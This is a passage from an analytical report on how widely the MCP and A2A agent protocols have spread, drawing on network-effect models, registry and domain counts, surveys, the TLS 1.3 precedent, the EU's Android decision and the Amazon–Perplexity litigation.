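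The agents also have to keep that support while there are few servers. An agent maker with many users can probably leave an unused feature in place, whereas a telephone customer with nobody to call would soon cancel.

Companies can also support several protocols at once. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that competition between incompatible networks is unstable at first and later tips to a monopoly, and newcomers then struggle to enter. That result depends on incompatibility. Schmalensee argues that lock-in is much less likely when people can switch easily or use two services side by side, citing MySpace, which had an early lead but lost almost everything to Facebook. A software company that supports both MCP and A2A has less to fear from picking the wrong one and less reason to wait. It can also drop a protocol quickly if its partners leave.

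Adapters that translate between products weaken the need to agree even further. Katz and Shapiro point out that a common standard has to benefit every firm that joins it, unless the firms can compensate each other, because any one of them can refuse. A single firm can build an adapter without anyone's consent. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. Firms with small networks usually have the most to gain from compatibility, while firms with large networks tend to resist it and may go to court to block an adapter.

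Adapters can also combine networks that would each have failed. For example, at the cost of 0.16, where the critical mass is 20%, two rival protocols that have each attracted 12% of companies would both shrink to nothing alone. If someone builds a good translator between them, they form a network of 24%, which grows to 80%. This growth starts without either protocol first becoming cheaper or gaining a user, so nobody could have predicted it by counting either one's users.

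But the translator has to be good. In *From Glue-Code to Protocols*, Li and Xie (2025) examine the case where an A2A Agent Card presents MCP tools as skills. A skill has much less detail than a tool's schema, and they expect mismatches between the two to be a major source of errors. They also argue that network effects among agents depend on good ways to find partners and judge their reliability, as well as on wide adoption. A supplier doesn't count toward n for an agent that can't find or trust it.

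### From adoption to connectivity

The adoption model counts compatible companies whether or not they are linked. In one of Shy's examples, two groups of consumers buy the same brand but gain nothing from each other because they are not linked.

The number of links in a network also has a threshold, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied around 1960. If links are placed at random between pairs of agents in a large network, the agents form many small groups while they have fewer than one link each on average. Once the average rises above one, a giant component appears, which is a connected group containing a fixed share of the network, however large the network is.

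The size of the giant component follows from a short argument. Call its share of all agents S. An agent is outside it only if every agent it links to is also outside. In a large random network, the chance of this is exp(−cS), where exp is the exponential function. The share inside is therefore:

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

For c up to one, the only solution is S = 0. Above one there is also a positive solution, which grows quickly as c increases. The table gives the formula's results for 100,000 agents. Its last column is S², the chance that two randomly chosen agents both belong to the giant component and so have a path between them.

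| Average links per agent (c) | Total links | Agents in the giant component | Pairs with a path through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 55,000 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 75,000 | 58% | 34% |
| 2.0 | 100,000 | 80% | 63% |

With 25,000 links, the largest group has a few dozen agents. Between 55,000 and 75,000 links, the number of links grows by 36%, but the number of pairs with a path grows about elevenfold. Somebody who counted only links would see steady growth. If the number of links doubles every year, the network goes from no giant component to one with 80% of the agents in a single year. The change at c = 1 is slightly blurred because the number of agents is finite.

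Crossing the adoption threshold can also push the network past the connectivity threshold. Suppose each company wants to trade with four others on average, and a link forms only when both sides have adopted the protocol. If a share n of companies has adopted, and adoption doesn't depend on who wants to trade with whom, each adopter has 4n links on average. At 20% adoption that is 0.8, too few for a giant component. If adoption then passes its critical mass and climbs to 80%, each adopter has 3.2 links on average, and about 95% of adopters belong to one connected group. If each company wanted only one partner on average, even 80% adoption would leave the network in small pieces.

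### Where the random network misleads

Real companies don't choose partners at random. Suppose every company runs ten agents that are all linked to one another but not to any other company's agents. Each agent has nine links, far above the threshold, yet no connected group contains more than ten agents. To study links between different developers' agents, it makes more sense to treat each company as a single point and count only the links between companies.

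Hubs cause the opposite error. Suppose 3,000 out of 10,000 agents use the same server and the other 7,000 have no links. The average is only about 0.6 links per agent, so the formula predicts no giant component, but the server already connects 30% of the agents. A hub can also make a connected group grow gradually, because new agents join it one at a time. The group grows suddenly when hubs connect to each other. If two servers each connect a different 30% of the agents, a single link between the servers creates a group of 60%.

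Login rules and contracts block some links that the protocols allow. If companies would use two links each on average but security reviews stop half of them, c falls from two to one and the giant component disappears. Near the threshold, a modest change in security rules can therefore connect or disconnect many companies.

Requiring a login doesn't necessarily stop a disturbance from spreading, though. The pump manufacturer may have permission to order from the valve supplier but no access to the foundry that supplies it. If the manufacturer places an unusually large order, the supplier can use its own login to place a large order with the foundry, so the effect still reaches the foundry.

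A disturbance may also stop partway along a path through the network. The supplier may have enough stock, or a manager may notice the strange order. If a disturbance crosses each link with probability q, independently of the others, each agent has on average cq links that carry it. The threshold for a widespread disturbance moves from c = 1 to cq = 1, and the earlier formula, with cq in place of c, gives the share of agents it can reach.

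In a network with ten links per agent, if q is 0.20, then cq is 2, and a disturbance that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. If staff review orders and stop three-quarters of the faulty ones that would have gone through, q falls to 0.05 and cq to 0.5, and a disturbance affects only two agents on average, including the one where it began. The number of links is the same in both cases, so judging the danger also requires knowing q, which differs from one kind of failure to another.

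The giant component matters only for failures that spread from company to company or require many agents at once. The valve loop needs just two agents, so it can happen even when c is close to zero.

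## How far have MCP and A2A spread?

The adoption model in the previous section depends on the share of companies that support a protocol, and the connectivity model depends on how many links their agents have. The published figures for MCP and A2A don't directly measure either. Most count downloads, supporters, directory listings or web addresses, so they describe agents that are compatible or reachable. The evidence on the third stage, in which agents exchange work with outside agents, comes from consultations, a survey and the protocols' own promoters.

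### What do 97 million downloads mean?

People often measure MCP's success by one number, 97 million downloads a month. This number covers the Python and TypeScript development kits, the ready-made code from which programmers build MCP clients and servers. According to *Protocols in Production*, a newsletter article from AI Central, MCP had passed that number by February 2026. Press reports were still repeating it in May. Monthly downloads of a fast-growing protocol should have changed by then, so the reports were probably copying an older figure. That figure may date from December 2025, when Anthropic announced that it was handing MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, but this is unconfirmed.

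A download is one computer fetching one package. A programmer may download a package once, but many teams test their software in a fresh environment after every change, and each test can download it again. A team that runs 50 such tests a day adds about 1,500 downloads a month. The 97 million downloads could therefore come from about 65,000 such teams or from 97 million people who each installed the kit once. Installing a package can also download others it depends on, so a programmer may download an MCP kit without ever using it.

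The total can also understate use. The valve supplier could download a kit once, build a server and offer it to thousands of buyers who download nothing from the package library. The 97 million figure therefore shows that a lot of software is compatible with MCP, but it's a poor guide to the number of users and doesn't measure links.

Downloads of individual servers are more informative because they show what people want the tools for. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. It has download records for 3,854 servers, which offer about a quarter of those tools. Software development and other computing work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the server downloads. Most downloads are therefore probably by programmers who want to give a coding agent access to their files, code and databases, which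 creates few links between companies.

Stein also sorts tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. An agent would need an ordering tool to start the runaway valve order, not just access to the supplier's price list. Stein calls these downloads "usage" but notes that they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

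Public download counts also exclude people who switch to a built-in version. Stein cites an unofficial Google Calendar server that a developer published in December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar connection to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. Stein takes this as evidence that public tools are an early sign of wider use. But a public tool's download count can also level off or fall just as ordinary users begin to connect to the same service through built-in versions.

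The number of servers has also become easier to inflate. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. When a coding agent can write a server in an afternoon, a developer may publish one that nobody has asked for, so a rising number of servers is weaker evidence of demand than it was when each one took a programmer a week.

### How many servers can outsiders reach?

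The clearest recent count of MCP servers comes from the project's official registry. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) surveyed the whole registry twice, 39 days apart, and recorded how each server ran, according to its publisher.

| How the server runs | 14 July 2026 | 22 August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed locally only | 8,340 | 10,530 | 26% |
| Hosted only | 7,057 | 12,004 | 70% |
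| Both | 852 | 1,224 | 44% |
| Not declared | 299 | 377 | 26% |
| Total | 16,548 | 24,135 | 46% |

The registry gained about 195 servers a day, and hosted-only servers overtook locally installed ones.

That change matters more for interconnection than the total does. Users copy a locally installed server and run it on their own machines, so strangers can get the software from its listing but can't use the listing to contact anyone running it. A hosted server runs at a web address, where agents from many companies can use the same program and affect each other through it, as the 30 valve buyers did when they shared one stock list. Only hosted servers are reachable in the sense of the four stages. Their number, including those that can also run locally, rose 67%, from 7,909 to 13,228.

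At that pace, the number of hosted servers would double about every 53 days. If links between agents grew equally fast, and people took six months to detect and repair a failure, the network would be about eleven times as large by the time they finished. But this calculation is unreliable. Afsar warns that two counts can't establish a trend, and one hosting company that registered its whole catalogue in August could have produced much of the increase. A new server also adds no link until outside agents start using it.

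*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) gives a much smaller number for the same registry. It found only 29 hosted servers there and treated them as the complete population. Sohail dates the data to June 2025, when MCP was seven months old, and the number would be low if the registry had only just started. The date is doubtful, though, because Sohail scanned the servers with a tool that the paper's own references date to 2026.

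An incomplete collection would also explain the count of 29. The official registry returns its list in pages, and Afsar's program went through every page and recorded whether it had reached the end. Sohail mentions going through pages only for a second directory, Smithery. A program that stopped after the official registry's first page could easily have found only 29 hosted servers. Sohail's paper doesn't give enough information to choose between these explanations, so the 29 doesn't belong on a growth curve. Joining it to Afsar's July count would show a 270-fold increase in 13 months that may never have happened.

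### How many of the listings work?

Before the official registry grew rapidly in 2026, most counts came from commercial and volunteer-run marketplaces. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected listings from six of them in the summer of 2025. After merging duplicates, they had 17,630 entries and judged 8,656 of them, or 49.1%, to be valid. (Elsewhere the paper gives 17,313 and 8,401, or 48.5%.) The six marketplaces listed about 48,100 entries in total, so adding up their own counts would have given nearly three times the number of distinct projects.

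Guo and colleagues used a rule-based filter that counted an entry as invalid if it was an empty placeholder, an unchanged copy of someone else's code, an unaltered template, or a project that nobody had updated for a year. They flagged projects with fewer than five source files for review. Pass rates differed widely between marketplaces, with 43% of servers passing on MCP.so and 26% on MCP Market. The researchers checked 500 entries by hand and found that the filter identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy.

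One of their results casts some doubt on the filter. They report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for more than a year, although their rule should have excluded such projects and MCP was only ten months old when they finished collecting data. Some listings may have pointed to older software that had gained MCP support elsewhere. Whatever the reason, "about half" is a fairer statement of the result than 49.1%.

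Afsar tested whether servers run, which is a stricter question. From 7,258 locally installed servers in one common package format, Afsar drew 400 at random, started each one once and tried to complete MCP's opening handshake. Here is what happened:

| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start or connect | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
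| Package no longer available | 2 | 0.5% |

Afsar made no repairs or second attempts, so the true share of usable servers is somewhat higher. Some of the 53 that needed credentials presumably work for people who have them. A hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers did much better on the same test, with 16 completing the handshake, so studies that start from popular servers overstate how many servers work overall.

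The servers that did run followed the standard closely. Together they offered 2,766 tools, and Afsar found no serious error in any tool's formal description of its inputs. An agent built by someone with no connection to a working server should therefore have little trouble with its format, though the agent may have to try two listings to find a server that works.

Hosted servers need a different test, which is whether they respond. Sohail tried 179 addresses, 29 from the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that both lists and hosts MCP servers. Only 76 accepted a connection within five seconds. The rate was 69% for the official registry and 37% for Smithery, where Sohail had deliberately included little-used servers. Of the 76, 63 required a login before showing their tools, so an outsider can find these servers without being able to use them.

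Afsar cites an audit by Padilla of 414 hosted servers on the open internet. Of those confirmed as working, 41.6% disappeared within three days.

The studies by Guo, Afsar and Sohail report similar figures of 49%, 49% and 43%, but they don't confirm one another because they measured different things. Guo and colleagues judged projects mostly by their code and history, Afsar launched programs, and Sohail contacted addresses. A project can pass one of these tests and fail another, as when well-kept code fails to start or a neglected server keeps answering for years. If Sohail's 69% for the official registry still held in August 2026, about 9,100 of its 13,228 hosted servers would answer, but the margin of error is wide because the sample was only 29.

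### Who hosts the servers?

Of the 76 servers that Sohail reached, 65 (86%) were on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web. The 76 servers score 0.736 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's share. The index is 1 when one firm has everything, and Sohail uses 0.25 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

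Much of that comes from how Sohail chose the sample. Fifty-six of the 76 servers belong to Smithery and share its web domain, so they are closer to one customer's choice of network than to 56 separate choices. Sohail notes this problem when measuring Smithery's share but still calculates the index over all 76. If all of Smithery's servers were on Cloudflare's network, nine of the remaining 20 were as well, and the index for those 20 falls to about 0.28. That is still just above the threshold, but 20 servers are too few to support strong conclusions about thousands.

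Because of this concentration, a Cloudflare outage could make agents lose their tools all at once, even if their developers have never dealt with one another. In the previous section's terms, Cloudflare is a hub for outages but not for runaway valve orders, because carrying two companies' messages on one network doesn't let their agents influence each other. A server with a Cloudflare address may also run somewhere else, with Cloudflare only relaying its traffic.

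### How many organisations use A2A?

A2A's promoters mostly measure its spread by the number of organisations that support it. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), that number grew from more than 50 in April 2025 to more than 150 in April 2026. Over the same period, Microsoft and Amazon joined Google in building A2A into their cloud platforms, and the developer kits went from being available in one programming language to five.

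The growth may have come much earlier than the announcement suggests. *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, an article on a personal website, reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by July 2025, three months after its launch. In August 2026, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) still gave the number as "over 150". If the earlier date is right, support tripled in three months, and over the next 13 months it either barely grew or grew without anyone updating the number.

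Support can also mean different things. When a cloud company builds A2A into its platform, many customers' agents become compatible at once, while a smaller firm may only lend its name. Either way, the number of supporters belongs to the first stage.

The claims about production use are potentially stronger evidence. The Linux Foundation reports that organisations already use A2A in their daily work in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, and A2A Protocol adds mobile platforms. Neither announcement includes the number of deployments or tasks, or distinguishes between agents inside one company and agents in different companies. A manufacturer might link its planning agent from one software vendor to its purchasing agent from another. Connecting two developers' agents is enough for an interaction failure, but the manufacturer controls both and can switch either off.

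A less favorable figure comes from the marketing trade press. According to the picture caption in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), published that November, only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. The caption doesn't identify the firms or who counted them, and its origin hasn't been traced. It's also unclear whether "use" means that the firms support A2A in their products or run it themselves. The figure can't be assigned to any of the four stages, and it deserves no weight until someone produces the list of firms.

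### What did a search of 36 million domains find?

A2A recommends a fixed address for Agent Cards, so researchers can check any domain for one. For *We Have All the Cards*, a study of how attackers could use cards to mislead agents, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million registered domains. The domains came from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Counting only responses that contained all eight fields required by version 1.0 of A2A, they found 310 distinct valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

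The search could have missed cards for several reasons:

- **Private distribution.** A company can put its cards in a registry that only its partners can search, or give a partner the address directly. Rijo notes that A2A allows both.
- **Subdomains.** The researchers started from registered domains. If the valve supplier publishes its card at agents.example.com, a request to example.com won't find it.
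- **Older formats.** Version 1.0 came out only in March 2026. The filter would reject a card that followed an earlier version and lacked one of the eight fields, even if other agents could still use it.
- **Several agents at one domain.** The standard path leads to a single card, while the company behind it may run dozens of agents.
- **Gaps in the index and failed requests.** Common Crawl doesn't contain every domain, and some websites block automated visitors or happen to be down.

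Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't report how many responses they received before filtering, so readers can't tell how much the strict format mattered. They also don't say when they ran the search. Their list of domains dates from March, and they last consulted Common Crawl's page on 23 September, so the 310 cards could have been counted at any time between spring and autumn.

The number could also be too high because some of the addresses may lead to demonstrations, to nothing at all, or to ordinary services with no language model behind them. Two of the researchers read every card to judge whether it looked trustworthy, but the team never sent any of the agents a task.

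If public A2A agents were as numerous as the 13,228 hosted servers in the MCP registry, the search would have missed nearly 98% of them. That isn't impossible, because large companies often keep such services on subdomains. But very few organisations have put an agent card on their main domain, where a stranger's agent would look first.

### Could private use be much larger?

Two companies that trade valves under contract have no reason to make their Agent Cards public. The private network could therefore be large even if the public one is small, and the only way to find out its size is to ask companies.

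Reid and colleagues did so for their August 2026 report, prepared by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They found that deliberate coordination between agents is rare, which is the best direct evidence against widespread connection. They describe the people they consulted as a selection of industry representatives, and the report thanks ten people by name for this help. That suggests a small sample, and nothing indicates that it was random. Companies with unusual projects may also have kept quiet about them. The result is good evidence of what some well-informed people in industry were seeing, but it can't be turned into a percentage.

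The researchers attribute the rarity to a trade-off between an agent's freedom and the damage it could do. Organisations use agents internally where a person can review the result or a program can check it, as with code. These agents work for individual employees, and most interact only by accident, when two of them edit the same document, calendar or codebase. The main exception is coding tools that start their own worker agents, but those agents usually come from a single developer.

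Agents that deal with customers can harm a company's reputation, and in sectors such as finance they may also be regulated. Companies therefore restrict them to jobs like extracting information from submitted documents or answering questions from an approved handbook. When such a system has several parts, often only one is active at a time, and it passes the customer's whole request to the next. This makes misunderstandings between agents, or anything like the valve loop, unlikely. Start-ups can accept more risk, and Reid and colleagues expected that they might be the first to find uses for less restricted agents. However, most of the start-ups they knew of were also selling tightly restricted agents.

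A survey from the same months seems to suggest the opposite. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte questioned 501 senior US business leaders between April and June 2026. Fifteen per cent said their organisations had "scaled, orchestrated multi-agent deployments". Another 43% were extending agents to more parts of the business, and 42% were still testing small numbers of them.

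Fifteen per cent of 501 is about 75 organisations, which is hard to call rare. Both results may still be right, because the survey's category includes organisations that orchestrate many agents whether or not any of those agents connect to another company. Executives may also describe agents as orchestrated where Reid and colleagues would see a single hand-off or a large number of separate agents. Deloitte also found that many of the 15% used their agents for low-risk work with little financial return. The survey suggests that coordination inside companies was more common than the Australian consultations implied, but it doesn't measure links between companies.

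An organisation can also have agents without connecting them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, in which 57% of professionals reported having agents in production. The two surveys reached different people, but comparing this figure with Deloitte's 15% suggests that most organisations with working agents had not yet coordinated them on a large scale.

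### Tools first, agents later

Here are the main figures for both protocols, sorted by stage.

| Stage | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | About 97 million monthly downloads of two development kits, by February 2026 | Over 150 supporting organisations, plus support in three large cloud platforms |
| Reachable | 13,228 hosted servers in the official registry, August 2026 | 310 valid Agent Cards on 36.1 million domains, 2026 |
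| Connected | No count of traffic between organisations | No count, only general claims of production use |
| Dependent | No count | No count |

At the second stage, MCP is ahead by a factor of about 40, or about 30 if only 69% of its hosted servers respond. Both ratios are very rough because they compare a directory that publishers fill in themselves with a search that could find only some of the Agent Cards. It is still fairly safe to say that MCP is ahead, as the adoption model would predict, because an MCP server is useful on its own and a public Agent Card has hardly any stand-alone value.

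The growth rates of MCP and A2A are harder to compare. MCP has counts from 2025 and 2026, though researchers made them in different ways. A2A has a single count of 310 public cards, which isn't enough to measure growth. The number could have been around 300 for a year, or it could have been 30 in the spring. The low count also doesn't rule out fast growth. If the number of cards doubled every 72 days, as the whole MCP registry would at its July and August pace, there would be about 10,000 after a year, though nothing shows that this is happening.

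Agents can also connect to each other without A2A. Online advertising is one of the clearer cases of agents dealing with each other across companies, with one company's agent buying ad space and another's selling it. Rijo reports that the model agents published by IAB Tech Lab, the industry's standards body, use MCP as their main route and A2A only for conversational queries. An advertising company that follows this design adds a server to the MCP count, where it looks like one more tool. If other industries do the same, the number of Agent Cards could stay in the hundreds even as agents from more companies trade with each other.

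## What could connect many agents at once, and what holds them back?

The MCP registry grew because thousands of publishers each added a server. Agents can gain support for a protocol much faster when they are copies of one product or run on one company's platform. A company can change every copy of its product already in use with one update.

Suppose a software company runs purchasing agents for 5,000 manufacturers, including the pump manufacturer, and adds A2A to all of them overnight. Every agent is now compatible, but how many can deal with outsiders depends on the company's chosen setting. If customers have to turn A2A on and 3% do, 150 agents can. If the company limits A2A to suppliers it has approved, all 5,000 agents may gain a few partners each. If it turns A2A on for everyone, all 5,000 can send work to any supplier's agent that accepts it, without anyone at the manufacturers having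 to decide anything.

### Have the large platforms turned connection on?

No large release so far has clearly turned on links to outside agents by default. OpenAI gave ChatGPT full MCP support in September 2025 through a test feature called developer mode. Paying users had to turn it on in their settings and add each server themselves, so most ChatGPT users gained no new link. The Google Calendar connection that OpenAI built into ChatGPT a month earlier takes less skill to use, but it also works only after the calendar's owner logs in and agrees.

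By April 2026, Microsoft had added A2A to Azure AI Foundry and Copilot Studio, and Amazon had added it to Bedrock AgentCore, all platforms on which customers build and run agents. The Linux Foundation claims that this positions A2A as "a default standard" for agents in the cloud, but that does not mean A2A is turned on by default. Azure AI Foundry lets agents offer an A2A address and look for outside agents, and AgentCore can host A2A servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Developers choose whether to use these features. Neither announcement suggests that agents already running on these platforms began accepting work from outside agents when A2A was added.

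Huawei has gone further, because it controls an operating system. It made A2A the standard way for Celia, the assistant built into its HarmonyOS phones, to work with agents inside apps. Celia can hand a long task to an app's agent, operate the app's screens through that agent or request recommendations from it. Tencent's messaging app WeChat is among the first large apps to connect with Huawei's assistant and those of other phone makers, letting users start a message or call through the assistant. The Agentic AI Foundation says this link uses "dual authorization". Huawei can update Celia on every HarmonyOS phone, but each app maker still has to build an agent and agree to the connection.

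The WeChat case also shows that counting links can be misleading. If ten million phones each link Celia to WeChat, all those links involve only one pair of developers. The two companies can test that combination before release, but if they miss a fault, all ten million phones may have it on the same day. The 5,000 purchasing agents would be harder to test, because each could meet suppliers' agents from a different developer.

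### How quickly can a few operators spread a protocol?

Web encryption is a well-measured precedent. Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts traffic between websites and the browsers or apps that use them. Version 1.3 became a standard in August 2018. *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* (Holz, Hiller and colleagues, 2020) combined scans of up to 277 million domains with records of connections on North American research networks and traffic from Android apps.

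Holz and colleagues found that TLS 1.3 was used in 19.5% of the connections they observed fifteen months after standardisation. The previous version, released in 2008, barely appeared in the same records before mid-2013. The IETF, which publishes the standard, also reports more use of TLS 1.3 in its first five months than of its predecessor in its first five years. Published attacks had helped push websites onto the older version, but no such emergency drove the move to TLS 1.3. Holz and colleagues attribute the fast adoption mainly to the web's concentration on a few large operators.

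Cloudflare turned on an early draft for its free and cheaper plans in September 2016. By October 2017 its customers made up 75% of all the domains with TLS 1.3 in the scans. In May 2019 they still made up 59.8% of the TLS 1.3 domains among the million most popular sites, though only 13.5% of the popular domains with any version of TLS. Other operators differed widely:

| Operator | Share of its domains with TLS 1.3 |
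|---|---|
| Squarespace (website builder) | None before February 2019, nearly 90% in March 2019 |
| SingleHop (hosting) | About 15% at the start of 2019, nearly 85% within four months |
| DigitalOcean (rented servers) | About 8% until mid-2019, nearly 20% by the end of the study |
| Amazon | About 4% in November 2019 |
| Microsoft Azure | Under 2% in November 2019 |
| GoDaddy (hosting) | Almost none in November 2019 |

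The jump at Squarespace is hard to explain unless the company itself made the change. The slower rise at DigitalOcean may come from customers updating their own servers one at a time, as Holz and colleagues suggest. Large operators could also slow the protocol's spread. Amazon and Microsoft had barely adopted the standard more than a year after it appeared, and both now offer A2A on their agent platforms.

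Across 54 national domains, the share of sites on Cloudflare correlated only weakly with the share with TLS 1.3. The correlation became fairly strong (0.56) after the researchers removed six outliers. Other large providers accounted for some of those outliers. In Sweden's domain, for example, the share of sites with TLS 1.3 rose from 4.5% to 38.6% between May and August 2019.

The web as a whole changed more gradually because operators adopted TLS 1.3 at different times. Among the million most popular sites, adoption grew from about 21% in May 2019 to 31% in November. A jump at one operator therefore doesn't imply a jump across the whole network, unless that operator is very large or several act together.

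Counting connections instead of domains changes which companies lead in TLS 1.3 adoption. Cloudflare accounted for most of the popular domains with TLS 1.3 but received less than 7% of the TLS 1.3 connections on the monitored networks, while Google and Facebook together received 77%. The public counts of MCP servers and Agent Cards measure addresses, so they could similarly miss the companies that handle the most traffic.

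Facebook could adopt TLS 1.3 early because it controlled both its apps and its servers. By August 2018 it reported that the protocol carried more than half of its traffic. A company that makes both buying and selling agents could connect them just as easily, but this would not connect agents made by different developers.

Control by a few operators also helped engineers find problems before the protocol was widely used. In December 2017 Google tried a draft in its Chrome browser for two weeks. That draft was incompatible with a widely used encryption library, and a new draft fixed the problem in early January, seven months before the final standard. Google could end the trial from one place, which would be much harder if thousands of independent firms were running it.

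The TLS 1.3 figures are good evidence that a few operators can make a large share of software compatible within a year or two, but they don't show how soon companies would let their agents trade. TLS 1.3 changed how a browser and a website encrypted a visit that was going to happen anyway, and both sides could use an older version if one lacked the new one. An A2A link between two companies usually means they start doing something new.

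### When must Android admit other assistants?

The law can also force a company to open its installed base. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued a binding decision under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms favour their own services. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must give competing assistants the same access to 11 Android features as its own assistant, Gemini. It must open these features in the next major release, Android 18, by 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

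The date affects a large installed base, since about 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices. Two of the features let an assistant act inside other apps. With structured integration, an app offers particular tasks, such as sending a message. With screen automation, the assistant operates the app in the background as a person would, for instance to order groceries. The Commission leaves the technical method to Google, so the decision doesn't require MCP or A2A.

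After the deadline, Google can no longer reserve these features for Gemini, but users must still install another assistant and consent to its access, and app makers still choose which tasks to offer through structured integration. Google may also require certification for five features, including both ways of acting inside apps. It must publish the final terms by 1 May 2027 and accept applications from that day, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Assistants that apply at once could have an answer by the end of May, so several could be certified by the time Android 18 arrives.

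*Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's competition blog, criticises this arrangement because it lets Google influence which of its competitors qualify. Some conditions are vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. A suspension could unfairly exclude a rival, but it could also stop a fault from spreading while developers look for the cause.

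The dates could still change. The Commission's April draft set deadlines in early 2027, and Wolters Kluwer thinks they moved because of discussions with Google. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), users will start to benefit in July 2027, but courts can still review the decision. TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine* reports Google's objection that opening Android could expose sensitive data and system functions to outsiders.

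### What happens when a platform refuses?

Amazon doesn't want outside agents using its site. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released a browser called Comet whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon had told Perplexity beforehand that it wouldn't authorise this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from the site.

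The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August 2026. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the user's browser. Because those servers don't contact Amazon's directly, the court reasoned that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law or its California counterpart.

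Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that an agent could still break those laws if it has more autonomy or if its maker's servers contact the website directly. It also notes that the court left open contract and other claims, including breach of a site's terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

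Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that people who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's Conditions of Use, which its customers have agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

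Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might survive (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the court dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether Amazon may keep such agents out.

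Better security might not end the dispute, because Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse agents. It objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, and Perplexity argues that Amazon wants people to see its advertising, which an agent ignores. A protocol that helped Amazon recognise agents could also help it block them. Some agent makers therefore have a reason not to identify their agents, and investigators would find it harder to trace a failure in a shop where agents look like ordinary customers.

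The Muse case also shows that one company can cut many links at once. Amazon didn't need a court order or the agreement of Muse's users to do this.

### Logins, contracts and liability

A company that makes an assistant controls its confirmation prompts and could change "ask me before every order" to "ask me before orders above $500" for all its users in one update. But it can't remove a login required by the server the assistant connects to, and most of the working MCP servers that Sohail reached required one. Inside a large company, though, one administrator may be able to approve a connection for thousands of employees.

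Companies may be slow to accept even a free change that needs no contract. Cloudflare at first left TLS 1.3 off for customers on its more expensive plans. When it turned the protocol on for them by default in May 2018, Holz and colleagues saw adoption rise by only six percentage points across Cloudflare's domains. Either few customers had those plans or some had turned the protocol off again. Among the 15 categories of sites the researchers compared, government had by far the lowest adoption, and finance and education were also low. They suggest that compliance rules may be the reason.

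Links between companies' agents need more approval than that, including a contract that settles who pays for mistakes. The Ninth Circuit's ruling treats the user, under two anti-hacking laws, as the person who enters the website, but it doesn't decide whether the user, the agent's maker or the shop bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Until contracts or courts settle that, a cautious company has good reason to keep its agents on narrow tasks, as most firms in the Gradient Institute's consultations did.

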